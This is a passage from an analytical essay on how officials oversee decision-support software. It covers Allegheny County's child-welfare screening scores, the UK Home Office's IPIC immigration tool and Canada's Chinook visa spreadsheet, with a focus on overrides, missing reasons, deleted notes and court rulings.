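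When the displayed score was from 11 to 15 but too low, staff sent almost 60% of families for investigation, compared with about 30% of other families with displayed scores in that range. The investigators, who never saw any score, then accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had evidently found signs of trouble that the displayed score did not reflect.

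Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as those with correct scores. Within the top range, they still investigated 57% of the families who were flagged only because of incorrect data, compared with 66% of all flagged families.

These results could have occurred without any screener noticing that a score was wrong. Screeners had heard the call and could look up the correct history in the county's database. A screener who ignored the score and read the history would also have made decisions closer to the correct score than to the displayed one. But staff cannot all have ignored the tool, because the share of referrals they investigated, among those whose correct score fell in the mandatory range, rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

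Screeners had doubts about the scores at the time. In a survey reported in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 72% thought a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11% thought so a moderate amount of the time. Some of these doubts may have been about the fault. If several screeners had recorded "score ignores three earlier referrals" as their reason for an override, the county could have traced the problem to the broken queries. Kawakami's interviewees later complained that the county discounted their feedback.

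The fault also shows the risk of reconstructing a score later. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the errors, so the stored scores were the only evidence of what staff had seen. Suppose the screen showed a 9 for a family and the supervisor closed the report. A reviewer who reran the model on corrected data might get 19 and conclude that the supervisor had overridden a mandatory flag. Reruns can mislead even when the software works, because facts such as the identity of the alleged perpetrator change as a case develops.

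### Experienced screeners and newer ones

Cheng and Chouldechova examined 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool existed, with 16 newer ones and 49 temporary staff. At the same displayed score, the senior screeners sent more families for investigation. The newer screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. With other referral characteristics held constant, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for newer screeners and 0.8 for senior ones.

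The researchers found no clear evidence that experience helped staff compensate for the faulty scores. They could not determine which group made better decisions because they had no reliable measure of which children had suffered maltreatment. If the pattern persists as senior staff retire, overrides could decline even though the model has not improved.

### Race and discretion

Stored scores also changed what Cheng and Chouldechova concluded about race. At the same displayed score, staff were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about Black children than one about white children. This gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the software fault, which had more often raised the scores of white families and lowered those of Black families. An auditor who had only the displayed scores would have attributed the gap to discrimination by the screeners.

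After the repair, a 5.5-point gap at the same score also largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the allegations, the children's ages and other details. This is somewhat reassuring about the screeners but not about the whole system, because if teachers or doctors report Black families more readily for the same conditions, the allegations already include that bias.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 referrals from 2010 to September 2019 to study whether the tool had changed the gap between Black and white children. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk referrals. It also narrowed the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals, the researchers could compare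 these families with families reported for abuse, since the county investigates all of the latter, whatever their score. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

Another study, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, and concluded that the staff reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The two findings are compatible, since staff with the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than either staff without it or the tool by itself. Override rates for each group, split by direction, would help show how much discretion contributes.

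### Families nobody visited

If nobody phones the hotline again about the boy and his sister for a year, the file won't show whether they were cared for. The grandmother may have fed them, washed their clothes and taken them to school until their mother recovered, or she may have left after a week and the children learned to hide how hungry they were.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) explains that the county's first model produced two scores for each child, the risk of removal if the county investigated and the risk of another report if it did not. The screen showed the highest score in the household. In an example from the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a family's score of 15 came from the older child's risk of another report, while that child's removal score was 12. The county dropped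 the prediction of another report from later versions because people may phone again for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

Evaluators have the same difficulty. The county's 2019 evaluation assumed that a screened-out child was safe if nobody made another report within two months. The draft on workload counted a decision not to investigate as correct if no child was removed within 90 days, and put the rate of missed cases at 2.28%. Both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it again. A toddler who never sees a teacher or doctor could be in danger for much longer than 90 days without anyone reporting it. Screeners cannot correct their own mistakes either, because they do not learn what happened to the families they assessed.

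When a supervisor overrides a low-risk default, an investigator visits the family and records what she finds. Overrides of high-risk defaults, which need explicit approval, are harder to evaluate because nobody visits the family.

Suppose the software flags 100 families, and supervisors follow 61 flags and override 39. Later reports reveal that 8 of the 39 families had already needed help. Nobody reports the other 31 again, so the number of wrong overrides could be anywhere from 8 to 39. Even if investigators found that half of the 61 visited families needed help, applying that share to the other 39 would assume that supervisors chose which flags to override at random.

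Some evidence could come from the county's "field screens", short home visits that staff make before they decide whether to investigate. These visits are required for some families, including those with a child under four, and covered about 10% of neglect and similar referrals in the tool's first years. Hospital records could also help, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency has visited, though the records would reveal little about whether a child is going hungry. In Larimer County, Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2022) randomly varied whether staff could see a similar score, and found that access to it reduced hospital admissions for child injuries.

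The county could answer the question more directly by investigating a random sample of the screened-out families. But it had decided to leave those families alone, and an investigation can harm a family.

The model predicts removal, but the county's current web page describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal depends on decisions by caseworkers and judges as well as on what happens to the child. A child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, even after a visit, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

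### The score investigators never see

If the supervisor had accepted the default, an investigator would have visited the boy's home without knowing the score. Caseworkers who later help or monitor a family do not see the score either. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county withholds it to avoid biasing investigators. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so they have little chance to talk.

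Withholding the score from investigators helps keep it from biasing their judgment. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 19 might interpret an empty fridge as neglect when it was only the day before payday. Withholding it also gives researchers a fairer test of the tool, because investigators who never saw a score could not have copied it. The separation is probably imperfect, since an investigator sent to a home over a trivial allegation may guess that the score was high.

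Parents and their lawyers "aren't allowed to know the scores", according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. According to the county's older web page, the score is not shared beyond call screening. That would exclude judges too, though the page does not mention courts. The Associated Press (2022) could not independently identify any affected families because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed.

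The mother could therefore learn what the teacher had alleged, but not that her daughter's score had made an investigation the default. If the tool had counted another woman's arrest as hers, she could not discover the error, and the investigator could not tell her about it. By contrast, someone who is refused a loan has a right to the lender's specific reasons.

The county could tell families more without compromising investigators' independence by giving parents the score, the main records behind it and any override once an investigation has closed. This would be harder if the case stayed open, because the score could reach a caseworker or judge through the family's lawyer. Some parents might also not want a high score mentioned in court. A court could let the lawyer check the inputs for errors without putting the score in evidence.

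### Objections and the county's replies

The ACLU objects that the tool makes children "risky" by association, since staff see one score for the whole household. In the invented case, the teacher was worried about the boy, but his sister's score triggered the high-risk protocol. A single score makes some sense because the county makes one decision per referral about whether to investigate. The record should still keep each child's score, so that a reader can tell whose history set the default. The ACLU also calls the tool's designers "shadow policymakers", because their choices about cut-offs and data affect families but get little public scrutiny.

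Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Many feared that the tool would increase surveillance and repeat existing racism, and some wanted the county to give the money to families instead. They also wanted affected families to have more say. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that these concerns did not appear justified. It noted that participants had not seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child welfare in general.

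The evidence on racial gaps is a serious but disputed answer to the charge of racism. Logan Stapleton told the Associated Press in 2022 that the tool was not reducing the impact on Black families, and called the county's claims misleading. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) later reported lower removal rates and smaller racial differences, but attributed them to the tool together with other changes in policy and practice. The evidence also does not address the objection of parents who wanted a say in how the county uses their records.

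Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an advocacy newsletter, claims that federal officials have been investigating the tool for disability discrimination since 2022 without publishing any findings. That claim needs confirmation from a stronger source.

The county defends the tool by pointing out that screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and dismiss one in four of the highest-risk ones. This argument is partly circular, because the county defines risk by the tool's own scores. The 2019 evaluation offers better support. It found that after the tool was introduced, investigators who had not seen the score judged that a larger share of the children they investigated needed further help. However, it found no general fall in repeat reports about the children whom staff had screened out.

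## The UK Home Office's immigration case tool

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials might do next about people liable to detention or removal. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Supervisors in Allegheny County similarly have extra paperwork to complete when they override their screening tool's default. The campaign group Privacy International argues that the Home Office's rule pushes officials to accept recommendations. The Home Office maintains that officials are free to reject them, and are even encouraged to.

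### From a rule to a recommendation

The Home Office explained how IPIC works to the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, the Information Commissioner, whose office included the explanation in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). IPIC applies "business rules" that the Home Office develops itself. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends a next action for those that remain. The Home Office says the tool "is not trained", so it presumably uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, although Privacy International calls it AI.

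A rule first runs on the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the results to suit their current priorities, and IPIC returns them in order of priority. An official accepts each recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not. Accepting does not start the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

The Home Office keeps the detailed criteria secret, so the ones in this example are invented. A rule selects people whose appeals have failed and who have no application pending, and recommends that an official consider removing them from the country. A manager limits the list to Leeds, which leaves 60 people. The official opens the file of the man fourth on the list and finds a letter from his solicitor, enclosing a new application that nobody has entered in the database. She rejects the recommendation and types "New application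 received 4 March". She could have accepted it without reading the letters or typing anything.

Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about which decisions IPIC affects. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* lists detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other departments. The Home Office told the Commissioner that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff do not use it to decide on removal directions or bail conditions. It said the tool "merely" recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise.

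That word is weaker than the Home Office's own description, in which a rule recommends an action and accepting the recommendation means that the action is appropriate. The two accounts could both still be accurate if, for example, IPIC recommends that somebody review a man's bail conditions without suggesting what they should be. Even then, the order in which IPIC lists cases can affect whose removal an official considers this month, just as UnitedHealth's coordinators could affect a patient's cover by choosing when to review it.

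### What officials have to type

A member of the public asked the Home Office for IPIC's training materials in October 2023. The Home Office refused, but released redacted versions a year later, after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists separate reference manuals for managers and caseworkers, as well as training guides for particular teams.

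Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes two differences between rejection and acceptance that the group found in the disclosed material. The Home Office pointed out a third to the Commissioner.

| | If the official rejects | If the official accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Required | Not required |
| Time in which the choice can be changed | Longer | Shorter |
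| Further step before anything happens | None described | Staff must enter the action in the main casework system |

Privacy International does not give the length of either period. If an official had seven days to change a rejection and one day to change an acceptance, then on the third day she could still turn a rejection into an acceptance, but not the reverse. The difference may exist because changing the choice in IPIC after somebody has entered an accepted action in the main system would leave the two systems inconsistent. The official may be able to cancel the action in the main system instead, but anyone who read only IPIC's record would still see an acceptance that she no longer stood by.

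As in Allegheny, the log should keep earlier entries as well as the last one. If the official first rejects the man's removal because of the new application and then accepts it three days later, the final entry alone will look like an ordinary acceptance.

### The argument that the design favours acceptance

Privacy International starts from the difference in effort between rejecting and accepting the tool's recommendation. An official who rejects it has to write a reason, which her manager can later dispute, while an official who accepts it writes nothing that anyone could criticise. The Commissioner's notice does not mention this difference, so it contains no Home Office reply to it.

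However, accepting may not be less work overall. Someone has to enter an accepted action into another system, which could easily take longer than typing "New application received 4 March". If the official who reviews the recommendation also enters the action, she might be tempted to reject recommendations to avoid the data entry. If a colleague enters it, or she can leave it until later, accepting is the quickest way to get a case off her list. The manuals' readers would need to know who enters the action to work out which choice is easier.

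Officials have longer to change a rejection of the tool's recommendation than an acceptance, which is weaker evidence of pressure to accept. The extra time gives managers more opportunity to persuade an official to reverse a rejection. But officials might also take more care over an acceptance because they know it will soon become final.

Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs". The Home Office told the Commissioner that there are no targets for how many recommendations officials accept or reject. These statements are about different kinds of target. An official who must get through 60 recommendations by Friday has a reason to deal with each one in the quickest way, even if she has no target for how many to accept.

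From this, Privacy International concludes that officials may rubber-stamp recommendations. It also argues that mistakes are likely to get through, because the database has already listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Those errors make the official's check more important, but they don't show that officials fail to check. Outside the Home Office, some of Allegheny's screeners told researchers that they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, and experiments covered in a later section measure the effect of such work.

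### The Home Office's answer

The Home Office's main defence is that IPIC only makes recommendations. The department told the Commissioner that a person reviews each recommendation when a decision would affect an irregular migrant, and that staff "are encouraged to reject" actions they consider inappropriate. The Commissioner accepted this and found support for it in the user guides.

The encouragement has some value, since new officials who read it will know that they are allowed to disagree. But the manuals describe what staff should do, and the screen they describe requires an explanation only when an official disagrees with the tool. The extra step after acceptance proves even less, because an official could type the action into a second system without opening the man's letters.

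The Commissioner's acceptance also has limited weight because he was ruling on a freedom of information complaint. He had to decide whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, and he did not examine how officials had handled actual cases. His notice does not settle whether the human review satisfies data-protection law.

The Home Office also has a good reason to ask for an explanation of each rejection. An explanation such as "New application received 4 March" shows that new applications are reaching the database too late. Whoever designed the screen may have wanted to improve the rules rather than discourage rejections, but it could discourage officials from rejecting recommendations either way.

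### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a team receives 1,000 recommendations in a month, accepts 950 without recording a reason and rejects 50 with a recorded reason. The override rate is 5%. A later reviewer can examine the officials' thinking in those 50 cases, but not in the 950 where they may have deferred to the software. The main casework system may explain some accepted actions more fully, and if so, the reviewer should read the two records together.

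The missing reasons can also make the officials' rejections look worse than their acceptances. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the officials rejected 40 of them and accepted the other 20. Suppose they also rejected 10 recommendations that were right.

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no reason | 930 | 20 | 950 |
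| Rejected, with a reason | 10 | 40 | 50 |

A reviewer who reads all 50 explanations will find 10 mistakes and may report that officials are wrong in 20% of their rejections. The report will omit the 20 mistaken acceptances, because they had no explanations to read. A manager who relies on it might tell the team to reject less often, although officials prevented four wrong actions for every sound one they blocked, and mistaken acceptances were twice as common as mistaken rejections. A mistaken rejection may delay an action that the Home Office was entitled to take, whereas a mistaken acceptance may lead to a person's detention.

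### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An acceptance rate would be a useful start, but neither the Home Office's answers in the Commissioner's notice nor Privacy International's accounts of the disclosed documents give one. The Home Office could probably calculate it from the choices that officials enter. The Commissioner agreed that the Home Office could withhold other details on the ground that migrants could use them to avoid enforcement. The requester had objected that knowing what the tool recommends would not help anyone get around it unless they also knew the weight of each factor and could change those factors. Whoever was right, an overall acceptance rate seems unlikely to help anyone evade removal.

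As with nH Predict, a high rate of agreement could mean either that officials defer to the tool or that its recommendations are good. A low rate would be more informative, because if officials rejected 40% of recommendations, Privacy International would find it hard to argue that the screen stops them from disagreeing. Officials might still accept too many, though.

Blind review of a random sample would be a better test, and UnitedHealth could also use it for its denials. Experienced caseworkers would decide cases in which officials had accepted IPIC's recommendation, mixed with some in which they had rejected it. They would work from the files as they stood at the time, without seeing the recommendation or the first official's choice. In the invented month, their decisions should differ from the recommendation in about 2% of the accepted cases (20 of 950). If they differed in 15%, the officials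 were evidently missing many wrong recommendations. The Home Office already takes a random sample every year to check its data and rules, so it could extend that exercise to the decisions.

The Home Office could also use the database errors to test whether officials check the tool's recommendations. It could find any recommendations that relied on a wrong immigration status that was later corrected, and count how often officials accepted them. Officials who checked the files should have caught at least some of the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a software fault in Allegheny in much the same way. The test would be fair only for errors that officials could have discovered at the time.

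Neither test would show whether the reason requirement caused officials to miss mistakes, because tired or badly trained officials miss them too. To isolate its effect, the Home Office could randomly assign some teams a screen that asks for a reason after either choice and leave the others with the current one. If the first group rejected more recommendations, and blind reviewers agreed with the additional rejections, that would strongly support Privacy International's argument. If both groups rejected the same share, the design would matter less than Privacy International believes, but the current screen would still leave reviewers without reasons for acceptances.

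### The complaint of August 2025

Privacy International complained to the Commissioner on 18 August 2025, this time under data-protection law. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the complaint as a challenge to the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data. It covers IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses when it reviews GPS tracking of people on immigration bail.

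The group argues that IPIC's reason requirement and different time limits are unfair because they discourage proper scrutiny. It also objects that managers can filter cases by nationality and that the people affected are not told about the tool. In the notice, the Commissioner reminds people that they can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, but those who have never heard of IPIC are unlikely to request the record of what it recommended in their cases.

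At each quarterly review, the monitoring tool can recommend whether a person should keep wearing an ankle tag or move to a "non-fitted device", a tracker that is carried instead. It can also produce a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before the person can make that move. According to Privacy International, the reviewing official can only accept or reject the recommendation, and no one meaningfully reviews the score. If so, even a record that gave detailed reasons for every acceptance and rejection would omit the score that set the person's minimum time on the tag.

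The tool's inputs may be misleading too. Privacy International found signs of an unpublished policy that automatically treats any loss of contact with a tag as a breach of bail. If a tag's battery fails overnight, the tool could treat the wearer as having broken bail conditions. An official who sees only the number of breaches would have no reason to question the recommendation. The record should therefore include the cause of each gap in contact, if known.

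In its complaint, the group asks the Commissioner to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. Computer Weekly reports that the group had previously won a complaint about GPS tagging. It is unclear whether the Commissioner had ruled on the new complaint by the end of 2026. Privacy International's summary, still online in August 2026, gives no outcome, but it dates from 2025 and may be out of date.

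### Three other ways to ask for reasons

The Home Office could ask for reasons after both choices, after a random sample of choices or after neither. The table applies each option to the invented month. It assumes that a reason takes one minute to type and that officials still accept 950 recommendations and reject 50, although a different screen might well change those numbers.

| Reasons required for | Reasons typed | Total time | Acceptances with a reason | Extra typing to reject |
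|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections only, as now | 50 | 50 minutes | 0 | 1 minute |
| Both choices | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 950 | None |
| A random 10% of all choices | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | About 95 | None |
| Neither choice | 0 | None | 0 | None |

Not asking officials for any reasons would be the easiest way to remove the difference in effort, but the Home Office would lose the 50 explanations that show where its rules fail. A man whose removal an official had twice rejected might also appear on the list again, with no warning to the next official. Blind review could still measure how often officials were wrong, but not reveal their reasoning.

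Requiring officials to give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation would put an explanation in the file for every person on the list. But officials might soon type "appropriate" 950 times, much as doctors pick whichever menu option closes a drug alert. Adding a required field on the screen for a fact that someone else can check, such as the date of the latest letter on the file, could reduce this. An official could still invent the date, but a reviewer could discover that. This option would take nearly 16 more hours a month than the current rule, which is a lot for deciding whose file to open first but fairly little for decisions about detention.

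If the software requires explanations for a random sample of cases, the official should make her choice before it shows whether she has to explain it. Otherwise she could pick whichever choice avoids the typing. She must then be free to change her mind. If she opens the file to write her explanation and finds the solicitor's letter, the software should let her reject the recommendation and record both choices. Simply adding the sample to the current rule would be a mistake, because accepting would then take six seconds of typing on average, while rejecting would still take a minute.

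Sampling would help managers supervise the team but would do little for any one migrant. A 10% sample would include about two of the 20 mistaken acceptances in the invented month, with a 12% chance of including none. Over a year it should include about 24, enough for a manager to notice if many involved unread letters. IPIC would still contain no reason for the other 216 people, which could matter if they challenged a decision in court, as the Canadian cases in the next section illustrate.

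The Home Office could require officials to give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation when the proposed action is detention or removal, and require reasons for only a sample of other recommendations. It could also give officials the same amount of time to change either choice, which would require no extra typing.

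## Canada's Chinook software and the notes it did not keep

The Home Office's IPIC tool does not prompt officials for a reason when they accept its recommendation. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps officers' reasons but deletes the spreadsheet they worked in. The spreadsheet comes from Chinook, a tool that shows visa officers many applications at once, with space for notes and for warnings called risk indicators. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

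Chinook is still a good test case for whether a file must show what the officer saw. A warning can appear beside an applicant's name before the officer has decided anything, and it may affect how he reads the rest of her application, whether the warning came from a colleague or a machine-learning model.

### One row in the spreadsheet

Officers can use Chinook for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, says that the department piloted the tool in 2018 and launched it in 2019. Chinook saves officers from loading many screens in the official case system, the Global Case Management System (GCMS), which is slow where internet connections are poor. A sample study in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18% to 30%. Balakrishnan (2021), in *Internal IRCC tool to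 speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, reports that immigration officers and in-house technical staff built the first version in Excel, without legal oversight.

Suppose a 34-year-old food technologist applies for a study permit to do a master's degree in Halifax. Her application is one of 40 rows on an officer's screen. The columns give her age, citizenship, marital status and reason for travel, and an assistant has added a summary of her savings. Beside them is a risk indicator, "verify employer letters from this city", which the office added after finding several forgeries. The officer types "plan thin? check letter" in the column for working notes. He later decides to refuse her application and ticks a reason on a list. Chinook suggests a paragraph about her study plan, which he pastes into GCMS. He deletes the spreadsheet at the end of the day.

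According to IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), officers submit the indicators themselves to alert colleagues to trends or particular concerns. They also use keywords for applications that may need quick handling, such as those for weddings.

In *Chinook*, the immigration lawyer Meurrens describes a pop-up message warning officers that the software does not replace reviewing documents, and that they should write their own note if the suggested text does not match their reasons. The warning is sensible, but nobody can easily check whether officers follow it. Balakrishnan found that Chinook does not track whether the officer went back to GCMS and opened the applicant's documents.

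### What reaches the official file

The evidence IRCC gave in court, together with its briefings, gives a fairly clear picture of what survives.

| Item | Kept in GCMS? |
|---|---|
| Application, decision and refusal letter | Yes |
| Officer's final notes, with the reasons | Yes |
| Risk indicators and flagged words | Yes, or "N/A" if there were none |
| Fact that the officer used Chinook | In at least some files |
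| Working notes | No |
| Spreadsheet as the officer saw it | No, though most of its contents come from GCMS |
| Whether the officer opened the documents | Chinook does not track this |

An IRCC official told a parliamentary committee that the department does not delete "any of the determinations of the officers or the rationale for their decision" (openparliament.ca). Jenny Kwan, an opposition MP, asked more specifically whether the department kept or deleted officers' working notes on individual facts (openparliament.ca). Applicants' lawyers complain that these notes are missing from the record, along with the indicators and the spreadsheets. The official and the lawyers can both be right about the working notes, because IRCC evidently does not count them as rationale. In the invented case, IRCC would have kept the paragraph about the study plan and lost the working note "plan thin? check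 letter".

IRCC told officers to delete the spreadsheets daily because they posed privacy risks and would need heavy redaction before anyone outside the department could see them. These are good reasons not to keep a sheet with 40 people's details on it. But the software could copy each applicant's row into that applicant's file, which would avoid most of the redaction.

The gaps also make it hard to measure Chinook's effects. The refusal rate for study permits rose from 34% in 2018 to 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020, and a lawyer for one refused applicant blamed Chinook. The pandemic or a change in who applied could also explain much of the rise. Comparing applications processed with and without Chinook would have helped, but according to IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2022), a reply to Kwan, the department could not tell how many had been processed each way.

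### A test case without a dispute

A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court for judicial review. The judge decides only whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the process fair, not whether the applicant should have a permit. If the decision was unreasonable or the process unfair, another officer usually decides the application again. The judge works mainly from the "certified tribunal record", the documents that the visa office supplies, and the parties do not get the broad discovery available in a damages suit.

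Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, wanted to take a two-year business course in Calgary at her uncle's expense. An officer refused her in December 2020, partly because the money did not seem "sufficient or available". The Federal Court (2022) upheld the refusal in *Ocran v Canada*.

The officer's notes contained no figures, so Justice Andrew Little calculated the costs himself. Tuition of $31,964, plus $10,000 a year for room and board and $3,000 a year for other costs, came to about $58,000 over two years. The uncle had about $25,000 in cash and $90,000 in a registered investment account, which is harder to draw on. Little concluded that the officer could reasonably have found the cash insufficient, but the notes don't show whether the officer made this calculation. A working note such as "2 yrs = 58k, cash 25k" would have confirmed it, while "funds OK" would have cast doubt on that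 conclusion.

The government's lawyers asked Little to decide whether the records supplied to courts were deficient because officers did not keep the spreadsheets, and they filed an affidavit about Chinook. Little declined because Ocran had not complained about the record and the government acknowledged that the issue had no bearing on whether the refusal of her application was sound. He left the question for a case with a real dispute about it.

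The law professor Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes *Ocran* as a failed attempt to win a court's approval for Chinook. IRCC took some comfort that the court had found a decision made with Chinook reasonable, but conceded that this meant little when the applicant had not challenged the tool.

### What Mehrara decided

Judges heard several challenges to Chinook in 2023. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) explains that applicants lost in *Haghshenas* and *Raja* because they could not connect the software to an error in their own cases. Applicants won in *Safarian* and *Khosravi* because the officers' reasons were illogical or ignored important evidence. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024) cites *Haghshenas* as confirming that an officer's use of Chinook is "irrelevant". Karas and Asadi read the case more narrowly,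 as holding that a general objection to the software is not enough but that an applicant can still show it caused a particular error.

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers directly raised the issue of the missing material. Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production workshop until the pandemic stopped it. She wanted to study management in Canada so that she could build a more profitable workshop. The officer who refused her saw no "logical progression" in this plan, and the GCMS notes show that the officer used "Chinook 3+".

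Mehrara's lawyers argued that the court could not review the decision properly without the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet. They also wanted the court to abandon, in every Chinook case, the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. The Federal Court (2024) rejected both arguments in *Mehrara v Canada* but still ruled in her favour.

Justice Michael Battista first said that Mehrara's lawyers should have filed a motion for the missing documents. They had thought a motion pointless because IRCC had already deleted the documents. Battista dealt with the issue as though they had filed one. On such a motion, whether a document is relevant depends on the error the applicant alleges. Mehrara's main complaint was that the officer's reasons did not fit her evidence, so Battista needed only the reasons and the evidence.

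Battista then considered each missing item. A Chinook manual compares working notes to post-it notes, and he treated the working notes as evidence of passing thoughts that the final reasons replace. He thought judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to go through an officer's thoughts at every stage. He found that the risk indicators did not matter because the GCMS entry was "N/A" and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. The spreadsheet contained nothing else that was missing from GCMS.

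Battista found that Mehrara's study plan explained in detail what the officer who refused her application claimed not to understand. The officer also failed to explain why Mehrara's ties to Iran would be weak if she brought her son but left her husband behind. Battista sent the case to a different officer.

Mehrara's lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, warned in 2021 that a court might be unable to review a decision without the officer's notes. Mehrara won without them, so review is sometimes possible. But Battista limited his ruling to this case and cautioned that deleting everything daily "may not reflect best practice", especially where an application has risk indicators.

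### Errors that only the missing notes would reveal

Battista's test of relevance works well for an applicant who can see the error in the officer's reasons, but badly for one whose only evidence of an error was in the notes. The food technologist cannot allege that a warning about her city influenced the officer if she doesn't know about the warning, and if she alleges nothing, the notes are irrelevant under the test. A patient's family has a similar difficulty when nobody told them a sepsis score existed.

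According to IRCC, her lawyer should find the indicator in GCMS. However, Balakrishnan describes officers copying indicators from the spreadsheet into GCMS by hand. If an officer forgot, or entered "N/A" by mistake, nobody could check GCMS against the spreadsheet, because it was deleted that evening.

"N/A" also covers only the warnings in Chinook. According to an affidavit quoted in *Mehrara*, another IRCC tool scans incoming applications for patterns that algorithms have found in past cases, such as those involving misrepresentation. Staff review what it finds, and the patterns they approve can become indicators in Chinook. The evidence described a firewall and an anti-bias process between the two tools, and Battista saw no sign that either tool had affected Mehrara. Still, a tool without AI can display a warning that began with an algorithm, so a useful record would give the warning's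 origin as well as its wording.

Applicants have few other ways to find out how officers used Chinook. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, argues that judicial review is a poor way to learn how officials use technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law. But a request cannot recover deleted notes, and IRCC refuses to release specific keywords because they could help people commit fraud. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca asked why the department withheld parts of Chinook if it was an ordinary spreadsheet, but even an ordinary spreadsheet can contain a sensitive list of what officers look for.

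### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

More recent decisions have relied on officers' stated reasons, sometimes to the government's disadvantage. In February, the Federal Court (2026) ruled for Zahra Akbar Pour Shandiz, a restaurant manager whose employer had promised to promote her once she completed an MBA in Canada. The officer had found her employer's letter short on detail but never mentioned her six-page study plan, which supplied much of what was missing. The government's lawyer suggested that the plan might have been too vague. Justice Thorne agreed that this could have been a valid reason but refused to speculate, because the officer had not given it.

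Thorne quoted *Mohammad Abadi*, a 2025 ruling that neither the minister's lawyers nor the court may invent reasons to support an officer's decision. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister's counsel can't replace* describes *Bista*, another 2026 case with the same outcome. Little's sum in *Ocran* is somewhat in tension with this rule. Judges may read an officer's reasons together with the evidence, but it is not always clear when they are supplying a reason themselves.

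These disputes concerned officers' reasons rather than deleted Chinook material. *Mehrara* is the latest Chinook ruling that Karas and Asadi discuss in their July 2026 review, though they may have left out a later one. No court seems to have considered Battista's warning about deletion yet in a case where an indicator was present.

### When the flag comes before the reason

There is a good case for judging only the stated reasons. An officer must be free to think "funds OK", then read the bank statement and change his mind. Like the triage nurse with her first guess, he might stop writing such thoughts down if lawyers could quote them. The rule also protects applicants. Mehrara and Shandiz won because the government had to defend what the officers wrote, rather than reasons its lawyers thought of later.

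The objection is that an officer can write an acceptable reason for a decision he made on other grounds. Chinook's notes generator opens only after he has chosen to refuse. That order alone doesn't prove he did this, since most people write their reasons after deciding, but a menu of stock reasons makes it easy to find one that fits the refusal.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have equally thin study plans. Chinook shows a risk indicator for 200 of them, and officers refuse 140 of these (70%). They refuse 320 of the other 800 (40%). Every refusal cites the study plan. If the two groups are otherwise alike, officers would have refused about 80 of the 200 without the indicators, so the indicators led to roughly 60 additional refusals. A judge reviewing the 140 refusals one at a time would find a plausible reason in each and might uphold them all.

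A comparison across files could reveal the pattern, as it can with a lender's overrides. IRCC says it does not track the use of indicators globally, so it would first have to collect them from individual files. It would also have to rule out innocent explanations. For example, an indicator may have led an officer to check an employer's letter and discover a forgery, although the forgery should then be the stated reason.

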